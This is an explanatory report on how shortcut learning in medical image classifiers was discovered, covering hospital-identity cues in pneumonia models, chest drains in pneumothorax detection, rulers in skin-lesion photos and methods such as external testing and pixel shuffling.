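# How shortcuts in medical imaging models were discovered

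## What a shortcut is and what counts as discovering one

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of images labeled "disease" or "no disease". An algorithm adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels, but this procedure doesn't specify what the disease looks like. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital, and that hospital puts a distinctive marker on its X-rays, the network can fit many of the labels by detecting the marker.

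A *shortcut* is a cue that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. A *cue* is a particular thing in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists text markers on X-rays, chest drains, surgical ink on skin and the type of scanner among the cues that earlier researchers documented.

Newer models still use shortcuts. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) call shortcuts an open problem and found them in classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks that one group trains on broad collections of images and other developers reuse. If such a network can detect a feature that correlates with the label, nothing stops the classifier built on it from using that feature.

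### Correlation, confounder, shortcut

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, note that researchers use "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior" for the same phenomenon. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was in fact watching the faces of the people asking.) A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), distinguishes the terms. A correlation is spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. A dataset can therefore be full of spurious correlations that a given model ignores, so anyone who claims to have found a shortcut has to show both that the correlation exists in the data and that the model relies on it.

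The survey recommends using "confounder" only in its causal sense, for a common cause that makes two things go together although neither causes the other. This report uses the word a little more broadly, for any property of the patient, scanner, hospital or dataset that is associated with both the image and the label. In the opening example, the hospital is the confounder and the marker is the cue.

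*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from correlations that arise when people collect the data. Chest drains are correlated with pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, because doctors everywhere treat it by inserting a drain. A hospital's marker is correlated with disease only because someone pooled images from hospitals with different shares of sick patients. This difference affects which shortcuts a given method can find. A model that depends on the marker should do worse at a new hospital, which will not have it. A model that looks for drains may still score well there, because the new hospital will also use drains.

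### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Developers set aside some of their images before training and test the model on them afterwards. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a reporting guideline for researchers, call this "internal testing". They reserve "external testing" for a completely separate dataset, such as one from another institution, and discourage the older word "validation" because it is ambiguous. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a similar guideline, also distinguishes internal from external testing by institution. By that standard, a test on unseen images from five hospitals is internal if the training images came from the same five.

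An internal test can show whether the model has merely memorised its training images, but it cannot expose a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same cue attached to the same label in both the training and test sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated shortcut learning with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would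 also fit any number of further pictures with the same arrangement.

Most researchers nonetheless report internal tests, at least in cataract care. The review *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum* found an internal test in 149 of 181 studies and an external one in 41.

### Two hospitals, worked through

Researchers usually report the result of a test as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

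Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 images each. The disease appears in 40% of the images from hospital A and 2% of those from hospital B. A model has learned only to recognise which hospital an image came from.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 | high |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 | low |
| Pooled | 420 | 1,580 | |

There are 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 ways to pair a diseased image with a healthy one. The model ranks a pair correctly when the diseased image comes from A and the healthy one from B, which gives 400 × 980 = 392,000 pairs. It ranks a pair wrongly in the reverse case, 20 × 600 = 12,000 pairs. In the remaining 259,600 both images come from the same hospital and the scores tie. Hence

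$$\text{AUC} = \frac{392{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 259{,}600}{663{,}600} \approx 0.79.$$

The AUC is quicker to calculate when a model gives only two different scores. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that it is then the average of the model's sensitivity (the share of diseased images it scores high) and specificity (the share of healthy images it scores low). Here that is (400/420 + 980/1,580)/2, again 0.79.

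Within each hospital, every image gets the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The model is therefore useless to a doctor at either hospital, although its pooled AUC looks reasonable for a first attempt at a diagnostic tool.

Testing the model on held-out images gives the same AUC, because the proportions are the same. If the developers set aside a fifth of each group, the test set has 80 diseased and 120 healthy images from A, and 4 and 196 from B. The model can even pass a calibration check, which compares predicted risks with how often the disease occurs. It only has to output 40% for every image from A and 2% for every image from B, since those are the disease rates in the two groups. Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training pushes models towards using a separate baseline risk like this for each group they can tell apart.

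A model that relies on a shortcut can also detect the disease. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.70 within each hospital but give the hospital more weight than everything else combined. It would still rank the 392,000 cross-hospital pairs correctly and the 12,000 incorrectly, but it would rank 70% of the same-hospital pairs correctly, compared with half for the hospital-only model. Its pooled AUC would be 0.86, and that number alone would not show how much of the performance came from detecting disease.

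Kina and Petersen measured such a mixture in a standard network. They trained it on chest X-rays in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases showed a drain and most of the other images did not. The AUC was 0.995 on test images where the sick patients had drains and the others did not, and 0.23 where this was reversed. A model that relied only on drains would have scored 1 and 0. When the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without a drain, the 0.23 rose to 0.73, so the network had learned something about the lungs as well. There were only 100 test images, but the difference between 0.995 and 0.23 is very large.

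The prevalences in the two-hospital example are plausible. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four public collections of chest X-rays. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.0% of the images in one (CheXpert) and 1.2% in another (PadChest). They trained models on one collection, then added a second, and tested on both. Adding the second collection lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, for example the diseased patients of one hospital, in 47 of 108 settings, even though the test included images from the added hospital. In 37 of those 47, the models improved on images that could be classified correctly from the hospital alone and got worse on the rest. In the example above, the rest are the 20 diseased patients at B and the 600 healthy ones at A. Better recognition of disease should not lower accuracy for any group, so this is good evidence that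 the models relied on which hospital an image came from. It does not show which features of the images identified the hospital.

### Suspicion, identification, confirmation

That gap is why we divide a discovery into three steps. *Suspicion* is having a reason to think something is wrong, such as an AUC of 0.79 on pooled images but 0.5 at each hospital. *Identification* is naming the cue. The cue that reveals the hospital might be a marker, a particular scanner's contrast or the way staff position patients, and the AUC would be the same in each case. *Confirmation* is showing that the model depends on the cue, for instance by painting over the marker and finding that the score changes.

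Naming a cue does not confirm that a network relies on it, because a network can carry information that it barely uses. Achara and colleagues cite clinical studies in which models encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always cause unfair predictions.

The steps can also happen out of order. Someone looking through skin photographs may notice ink lines before anybody has doubted the model. Some evidence, such as a heatmap with a bright patch over a marker that everyone already knew about, illustrates the shortcut but is not a step in discovering it.

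Six methods recur in the documented cases, and the question for each is which of the three steps it supplied.

- An external test runs the finished model on images from a hospital or dataset that played no part in training.
- Data inspection means that people, sometimes with tools that sort the images for them, look at the images, labels and acquisition records themselves.
- In a deliberate edit, experimenters add, remove or cover a cue and record what happens to the score.
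- Researchers can train a second model to predict the suspected cue from the image, which tests whether the image contains that information.
- A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that estimates how much each region contributed to the model's output.
- A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image, usually made by a generative model, that shows what would have to change for the classifier to change its answer.

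Experimenters sometimes check these methods with a planted shortcut, a cue they add to the training data so that they know the right answer.

*RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for modifying chest X-rays, sorts techniques for detecting shortcuts into heatmaps, shortcut testing and counterfactual editing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses four categories: model performance, perturbations, explanations and causal analysis. Neither scheme has a separate category for a person examining the original images and records. That is reasonable for a catalogue of algorithms, but a history of how shortcuts were discovered could leave out a good deal if it followed either scheme.

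The methods also differ in what an investigator must know beforehand. Somebody must already have thought of a marker before an investigator can cover it or train a model to recognise it. *RoentMod* describes shortcut testing as a test of shortcuts that the user specifies. Saliency maps and counterfactual images might reveal a cue that nobody had in mind. But according to *RoentMod*, experts have to review large sets of maps by hand, and Achara and colleagues object that most such analyses go image by image and assume that people can see the cue.

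### Reading the order from a finished paper

It is hard to tell from a published paper who noticed what first. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misreporting facts. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, restate his point that the formal structure gives a sanitised account and leaves authors no room to discuss the thoughts behind their experiments. A paper on a shortcut can present a drop in performance, then a heatmap, then a named cue, even if a radiologist on the team spotted the cue at the start.

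Researchers sometimes explain in a methods section why they ran a check, but less formal accounts help more. The study of pneumonia models across three hospitals has a preprint, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, and a journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, whose title no longer mentions confounding. One of the researchers also wrote a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, which describes early on the problem that motivated the work. For the COVID-19 models, there is a Physics World interview, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. These accounts too can make a discovery seem tidier than it was, because people give them afterwards from memory.

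The design of an experiment can also show that a team had identified a shortcut by a certain point, without relying on anyone's memory. A team that covered a marker in its test images had already identified that marker, whatever order the paper follows. The design does not show what made the team look, and if no methods section, interview or blog post explains that, the case has to stay undecided.

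## Testing models at another hospital

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues began as an external test, meaning a test on images from hospitals not used in training. In 2018 they knew of no earlier external test of networks that read X-rays. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The share of images labeled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

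| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The main result is in the bottom row. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on unseen images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.001).

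The network did about as well at Indiana as on unseen images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805), and better than on unseen images from NIH alone (0.733). Its AUC at Indiana was also higher than that of either single-hospital network. Its lower AUC at Indiana than in the pooled test therefore doesn't show that it got worse at a new hospital. The pooled AUC of 0.931 is what needs explaining, because it is far above the network's AUC at either of the hospitals in that test.

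The explanation is the same as in the two-hospital example above. Sorting the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues calculated this baseline, one of the most informative numbers in the paper, only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

The hospital can account for the rest of the 0.931 too. Given the case counts, a random pair of one diseased and one healthy image has a 73% chance of combining a diseased image from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a 2% chance of the reverse. In the other pairs both images come from the same hospital: Mount Sinai in 18% of all pairs and NIH in 7%. Suppose the network always scored Mount Sinai images above NIH ones, and ranked same-hospital pairs as well as it did in the separate tests. Its pooled AUC would then be

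$$0.731 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 \approx 0.93,$$

which is what the team measured.

This agreement doesn't prove that the network worked that way. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had a pooled AUC of 0.862, though it could not have learned that NIH images are mostly healthy. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so they may look sicker. Still, adding the NIH images to the training set raised the pooled AUC from 0.862 to 0.931, while the AUC rose only from 0.802 to 0.805 within Mount Sinai and from 0.717 to 0.733 within NIH. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from comparisons between images from different hospitals. Breaking down the internal test results by hospital is enough to show this, without testing at a third hospital.

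### Changing the pneumonia rates

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use a difference in disease rates between hospitals by varying that difference. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. Only the division of the cases between the two hospitals varied. The second column below gives the AUC that a model would get by predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from the rates in the first column.

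| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rises as the two hospitals' pneumonia rates move apart, whichever hospital has more of the cases. Sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai can't explain this, because in the last two rows the network did better by associating pneumonia with NIH. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. All four networks trained on unbalanced cohorts did significantly worse there than on their internal test, while the balanced one did equally well on both (P = 0.88).

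The evidence that the imbalance did any harm at Indiana is weaker. The balanced network had an AUC of 0.732 there (95% confidence interval 0.645 to 0.819), and the worst of the others had 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730). The intervals overlap, and only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia.

This experiment confirmed that the pneumonia networks depended on which hospital an image came from. It did not identify what in the image revealed the hospital.

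### The metal marker

After the external tests, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). They then divided NIH images into a grid of 49 squares and calculated how strongly each square indicated that the image came from NIH. The heatmaps they published as examples highlight a small metal token, which technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

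The network behind these heatmaps was identifying the hospital, not predicting pneumonia. It could probably have recognised the hospital even if every marker had been painted over. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares. The researchers had to subtract the average over the whole image to make the marker stand out. They suggest that the network may have used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

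Other accounts of the study also go further than its results. *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning* (2019) credits Zech and colleagues with observing that the Mount Sinai model used the "portable" tag on images from mobile X-ray machines, and that the NIH model relied heavily on chest drains. Zech and colleagues suggested only that a network might learn to use these features. Mount Sinai's press release *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems* (2018) states that the networks "cheated" by using the prevalence of pneumonia at the training institution. That is fair for the networks trained on two hospitals, but a network trained on one hospital cannot use prevalence to rank images, because it is the same for all of them.

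Some evidence does support the popular version. In the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech shows heatmaps from a network that he trained on NIH images to recognise diseases, and several of them highlight side markers and the word "PORTABLE". One image ranked at the 97.5th percentile for pneumonia risk. The strongest support for that score came from the lower edges of the frame, while two of the most suspicious areas in the right lung counted against pneumonia. But these are a handful of examples, and the NIH records do not state which scans were portable, so Zech could not measure how strongly portable scans were associated with disease. It is plausible that the pneumonia network used the marker, but Zech and colleagues did not confirm it, because they never covered a marker and scored the image again.

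Zech and colleagues did firmly identify one cue. They had trained another network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia model could use the department as a shortcut even within one hospital. The perfect score gave the team a reason to review the images by hand, which is how they found the cue. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive held the emergency images in inverted colours, with air appearing white, and these images also carried distinctive text. The team did not test whether a pneumonia model used the cue.

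### Falls without a shortcut

Most models do worse at a new hospital, so a fall in performance is weak evidence of a shortcut. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 systematic review, compared internal and external performance in 77 studies. The average fall was 6%, and results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, also from 2022, cites another review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external tests, and 24% did worse by more than 10%. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is about 12%, which is large but not extraordinary.

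Sometimes the only problem is the threshold, the score above which users treat an image as diseased. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose best threshold is 0.5 on NIH images but 0.8 on PadChest, a Spanish collection. A PadChest image that scores 0.79 should therefore count as healthy. Keeping the 0.5 threshold will cause false alarms and lower the model's measured accuracy, but it won't change the AUC, which is calculated without a threshold.

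AUC depends on the mix of patients. It is easier to tell pneumonia from the clear lungs of a healthy outpatient than from the lungs of an intensive-care patient with some other disease. A model can therefore have a lower AUC in the second setting even if it uses the same features of the lungs in both. The mix of patients can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, for which collection continued almost a year longer. The difference alone does not establish the cause, but it shows that AUC can fall this much without a change of hospital.

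Labels can also differ between hospitals, and Cohen and colleagues think this matters more than differences between the images. They trained networks on four public collections of chest X-rays and tested each network on the other collections, using whichever of 18 labels the collections shared. Predictions of an enlarged heart, edema and fluid around the lungs transferred best. For pneumonia, the network trained on the NIH collection did badly on the other collections, and the networks trained on those collections did badly on NIH images but well on the rest.

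One reason may be that the NIH labels mean something different. Radiologists relabelled some of the NIH images for a later competition, and Cohen and colleagues compared the two sets of labels using the F1 score, which is 100% when both sets mark the same images as positive and 0% when they have no positive images in common. The score for pneumonia was 10%. Part of the mismatch arose because the competition's radiologists marked any opacity in the lung, which Cohen and colleagues counted as pneumonia. This still supports their general point that "pneumonia" is not the same label everywhere, and no model can agree with two collections that label the same image differently.

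The pneumonia study also used NIH's labels, but Zech and colleagues labeled Mount Sinai's cases with software that counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH, and this difference in labeling, rather than a shortcut, may have caused the drop.

Cohen and colleagues' wider claim, that labels rather than images explain poor transfer, rests on less direct evidence. They argue that if only the images had changed, it would be surprising for more than half of the findings to transfer well while the others gave very variable results. However, shortcuts could produce the same pattern. A shortcut helps a network more when the disease is hard to see, and Zech's heatmaps suggested to him that his network relied on areas outside the relevant organ more for pneumonia than for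 an enlarged heart. Cohen and colleagues also found that the AUC on a collection was higher when the training data included images from it. This could be because the network learned the local labelling habits, local shortcuts, or both.

### Shortcuts without a fall

As the example of chest drains showed, a shortcut can also carry over to the new hospital. For example, two hospitals might each take half of their X-rays with portable machines, and find pneumonia in 30% of the portable X-rays and 5% of the others. A model that only recognises whether an X-ray is portable would give a high score to 86% of the images with pneumonia and a low score to 58% of those without it, so its AUC would be 0.72 at both hospitals.

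Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too ill to leave their beds, so Zech expected a model that treats a portable X-ray as a sign of illness to work at new hospitals too. Such a model tells doctors little they did not know when they ordered the scan. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, likewise warn that an external test alone may not be enough.

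Whether a test at another hospital exposes a model that only recognises portable scans depends on the hospital. All of Indiana's X-rays came from outpatients, who can normally walk to the X-ray room. There would be almost no portable scans for the model to recognise, so its AUC would be close to 0.5. The same model could pass at a hospital with many inpatients.

A test can also find no problem because it is too small. Neither of the networks trained at a single hospital had a statistically significant fall in AUC at Indiana, but the Mount Sinai network's AUC was still 0.046 lower there than at Mount Sinai. With 39 cases of pneumonia, the Indiana test could easily have missed a real fall of that size.

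Two models can do well on the same external test and still disagree about individual images. Cohen and colleagues found pairs of networks, trained on different collections, that had good AUCs on the same images but often disagreed about which ones were positive. They had already refitted the threshold for each test set, so badly placed thresholds don't explain the disagreement. We therefore can't tell from a good external AUC what a model has learned to look for.

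### Estimating the fall without a second hospital

Many developers have no images from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate external performance from the training hospital's data alone. They shuffle the pixels of every image at random. This destroys all anatomy but preserves the histogram, which is the count of how many pixels have each brightness. They then train a fresh network on the shuffled images with the original labels. If it does better than chance, something in the brightness values predicts the disease, and Ong Ly and colleagues assume that this is a product of how the hospital took the images. They subtract the excess from the ordinary internal result:

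$$\text{estimated external AUC} = \text{internal AUC} - (\text{shuffled AUC} - 0.5).$$

A network trained on the MIMIC-CXR collection had an internal AUC of 0.85, and its shuffled counterpart had 0.63. These give an estimated external AUC of about 0.73, and the network's actual AUC on CheXpert was 0.73.

Ong Ly and colleagues tried the method on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of breathing and hospital discharge notes as well as X-rays. These are six of their eleven comparisons:

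| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | CT for planning radiotherapy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
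| ECGs (PTB-XL) | ECGs (LUDB) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

They report that, on average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. The second figure understates the typical error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The average absolute error of the estimates across the eleven comparisons was about 0.05, which is still much better than the internal AUC. But the actual external AUCs all lay between 0.58 and 0.77, so guessing 0.70 every time would have given an average error of about 0.06, although nobody could have known in advance that 0.70 was a good guess. The estimate was no closer than the unadjusted internal AUC for three of the six comparisons that used the large chest X-ray collections, and it was off by 0.18 for the ECGs.

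Ong Ly and colleagues have good evidence that the brightness cues are mostly local. When they tested the shuffled networks on shuffled images from elsewhere, the average AUC was 0.52, so cues that predicted disease at one hospital were almost useless at another. This does not show that the ordinary networks used those cues, because a network given the whole image may do well without brightness, which is all a network trained on scrambled pixels can learn from. The formula assumes that the ordinary network learned everything the shuffled network could, which may be one reason it usually predicts a larger fall than actually occurs.

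Brightness can also carry real information about a patient. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of obesity, which raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may be visible in the histogram. The formula subtracts obesity's contribution along with the scanner's.

The method can also miss shortcuts, because it cannot detect a cue that leaves the histogram unchanged. It would easily detect the inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency department, which change the histogram. But if one hospital put its metal marker in the left corner of the image and another put the same marker in the right corner, the shuffled images would look alike. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest other ways of altering the images, such as masking out the lungs when the task is to detect pneumonia. Their method also cannot identify a cue, so a high shuffled AUC is only a reason to suspect a shortcut.

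Independent tests of the formula are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary photographs, not medical images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a network that learned to tell which of several large collections a photograph came from, with 82% accuracy. Shuffling all the pixels reduced the accuracy to 52%, but shuffling intact patches 16 pixels wide hardly reduced it. Much of what distinguished the collections was therefore in the fine texture, which pixel shuffling destroys. If images from different hospitals differ in the same way, for example because each hospital's software sharpens or compresses them differently, a network given shuffled pixels will miss much of what an ordinary network could use to tell the hospitals apart.

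## Looking at the images and the records

The chest drain shortcut came to light because a radiologist looked at the X-rays, a step the shuffled-pixel test doesn't need to raise suspicion. In 2017 Lauren Oakden-Rayner went through part of ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues also used. Software had produced its labels from radiologists' written reports, and Oakden-Rayner wanted to know how well the labels matched the images.

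### Chest drains

The labels often matched the images poorly. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints a figure from her December 2017 blog post. The figure shows X-rays labeled as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, with red boxes marking the wrong labels and orange boxes marking the doubtful ones.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner reported that 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a chest drain, often with no other visible sign of a pneumothorax. Doctors had already diagnosed and treated those patients. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so a model that recognises drains flags the patients who least need attention.

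In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues then measured how drains affected a network's results. "Hidden stratification" is their term for unlabeled subgroups within a class, on which a model may do much better or worse than average. The network was Zech's reproduction of a published model, trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner sorted the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and the team calculated an AUC for each group.

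| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

The paper presents the drain as a finding from the review of the network's mistakes. But Oakden-Rayner had described the drains in a paper two months earlier and had known the collection since 2017, so in this review she was probably recognising a cue she already knew. She may first have noticed it among a network's errors, because her blog post also covered a network she had trained on the same labels. Either way, a radiologist identified the cue by looking at X-rays, before the AUCs were calculated.

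The network scored 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on those without, which is good evidence that it relied on the drains. A drain lets the trapped air out, so a treated pneumothorax should be harder to see than an untreated one. A network that detected the air would do worse on treated patients.

Mislabeled images could account for some of the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains. If some of the "pneumothorax" images without drains actually showed no pneumothorax, the network would have scored them low and been marked wrong. If the network was equally good at both groups and scored the mislabeled images like any other healthy ones, about 39% of the labels in the group without drains would have to be wrong to lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.77. That error rate seems too high for mislabeling to explain the whole gap, even in this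 collection.

The three AUCs are also slightly inconsistent. If the team compared both groups with the same healthy images, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images, that average is 0.91, not 0.87. The team may have used somewhat different sets of images for each figure. The gap between the two groups is too large for this to change the conclusion, but the individual values are less exact than they look.

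Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with new networks and a different collection. They trained on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert and tested on both CheXpert and NIH images. The healthy images were the same kind in every test, without drains. Only the pneumothorax images varied: half with drains, all with drains, or none with drains. These are the average AUCs for the largest training set:

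| Test images | Half with drains | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

More training data improved the results but didn't remove the gap. On CheXpert, the gap was about 0.10 with 4,000 training images and 0.08 with 24,000.

The second row shows how a shortcut can hide a fall in performance at a new hospital. On mixed images, the AUC fell from 0.81 at CheXpert to 0.74 at NIH. If every NIH patient with a pneumothorax had already been given a drain, the AUC at NIH would also have been 0.81, and the developers would have seen no fall.

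Neither study tested the network on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, for whom a model that relies on drains should raise false alarms. Kina and Petersen included such patients when they reversed the link between drains and disease. Their test is therefore stronger confirmation, although they had deliberately made that link strong in the training set.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the drains in CheXpert without needing a radiologist. Two data science students with no experience of medical images learned from published guides what a drain looks like. They labeled the images independently, discussed their disagreements and discarded any images they could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. Drains are easy to see once somebody has explained why they matter, but it took medical knowledge to realise that a drain means the patient has already had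 treatment.

### The ruler beside the mole

The story about rulers in photographs of skin lesions is at least as well known, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It came from a group at Stanford University and is usually credited to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, is a three-page commentary that responds to two letters about automated diagnosis and does not report an experiment.

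Justin Ko, the last author, repeated the claim two years later in a magazine article by Riboldi (2020), *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnosis, from science-fiction to reality*. He said that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant" because such images were more often malignant in the group's dataset, and the algorithm had "inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant".

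Ko did not say how the group noticed this, how many images had rulers, how many of those were malignant, or how much a ruler changed the algorithm's output. It is unclear whether anyone at Stanford measured the effect.

The observation does not establish his explanation, though it is plausible, since a dermatologist is more likely to measure a lesion that looks worrying. Suppose that 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, and 20% of the others. A perfect classifier that ignores rulers would also classify images with rulers as malignant more often, 60% of the time compared with 20%, because more of those lesions are malignant.

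To tell the two apart, the group could have compared benign lesions with and without a ruler, to see whether the model gave more false alarms when a ruler was present. A better test would have been to add a ruler to a photograph and have the model score it again, as other researchers later did with ink marks and scale bars. The group may have done something like this informally. Dermatologists and engineers who work with a model every day can learn a lot about it that they never publish, and Ko's use of "appeared" suggests he was describing an impression.

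Some popular retellings claim more than Ko did in the interview. They say that the team discovered it had built a ruler detector by mistake, and that the network was the one from a famous 2017 paper in *Nature* that compared a computer with dermatologists. Kuprel, Novoa and Ko did work on that paper, but in the interview Ko referred only to "our work" and "our dataset". He also said only that rulers made a malignant result more likely, which could be true of a classifier that relied mostly on the lesion.

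Researchers therefore suspected the ruler and identified it as a possible shortcut, but no one has published confirmation. The suspicion is reasonable, and anyone training a skin cancer model should check for rulers. But the ruler is much weaker evidence of how people discover shortcuts than the chest drains are.

### Hip fractures and the hospital's records

An investigator can also look for a shortcut in the records that come with an image, as Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Badgeley and Zech had both worked on the pneumonia study, and Oakden-Rayner joined them for this one, so the group had good reason to expect a shortcut.

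The researchers used 17,587 X-rays, along with records of 5 patient traits and 14 "hospital process" variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. They first trained networks to predict each of these variables from the image. The networks could predict all 19 to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the scanner brand and 0.79 for a priority order. An X-ray doesn't show the doctor's order, so the last result means that something in the image correlates with how urgent the doctor considered the case.

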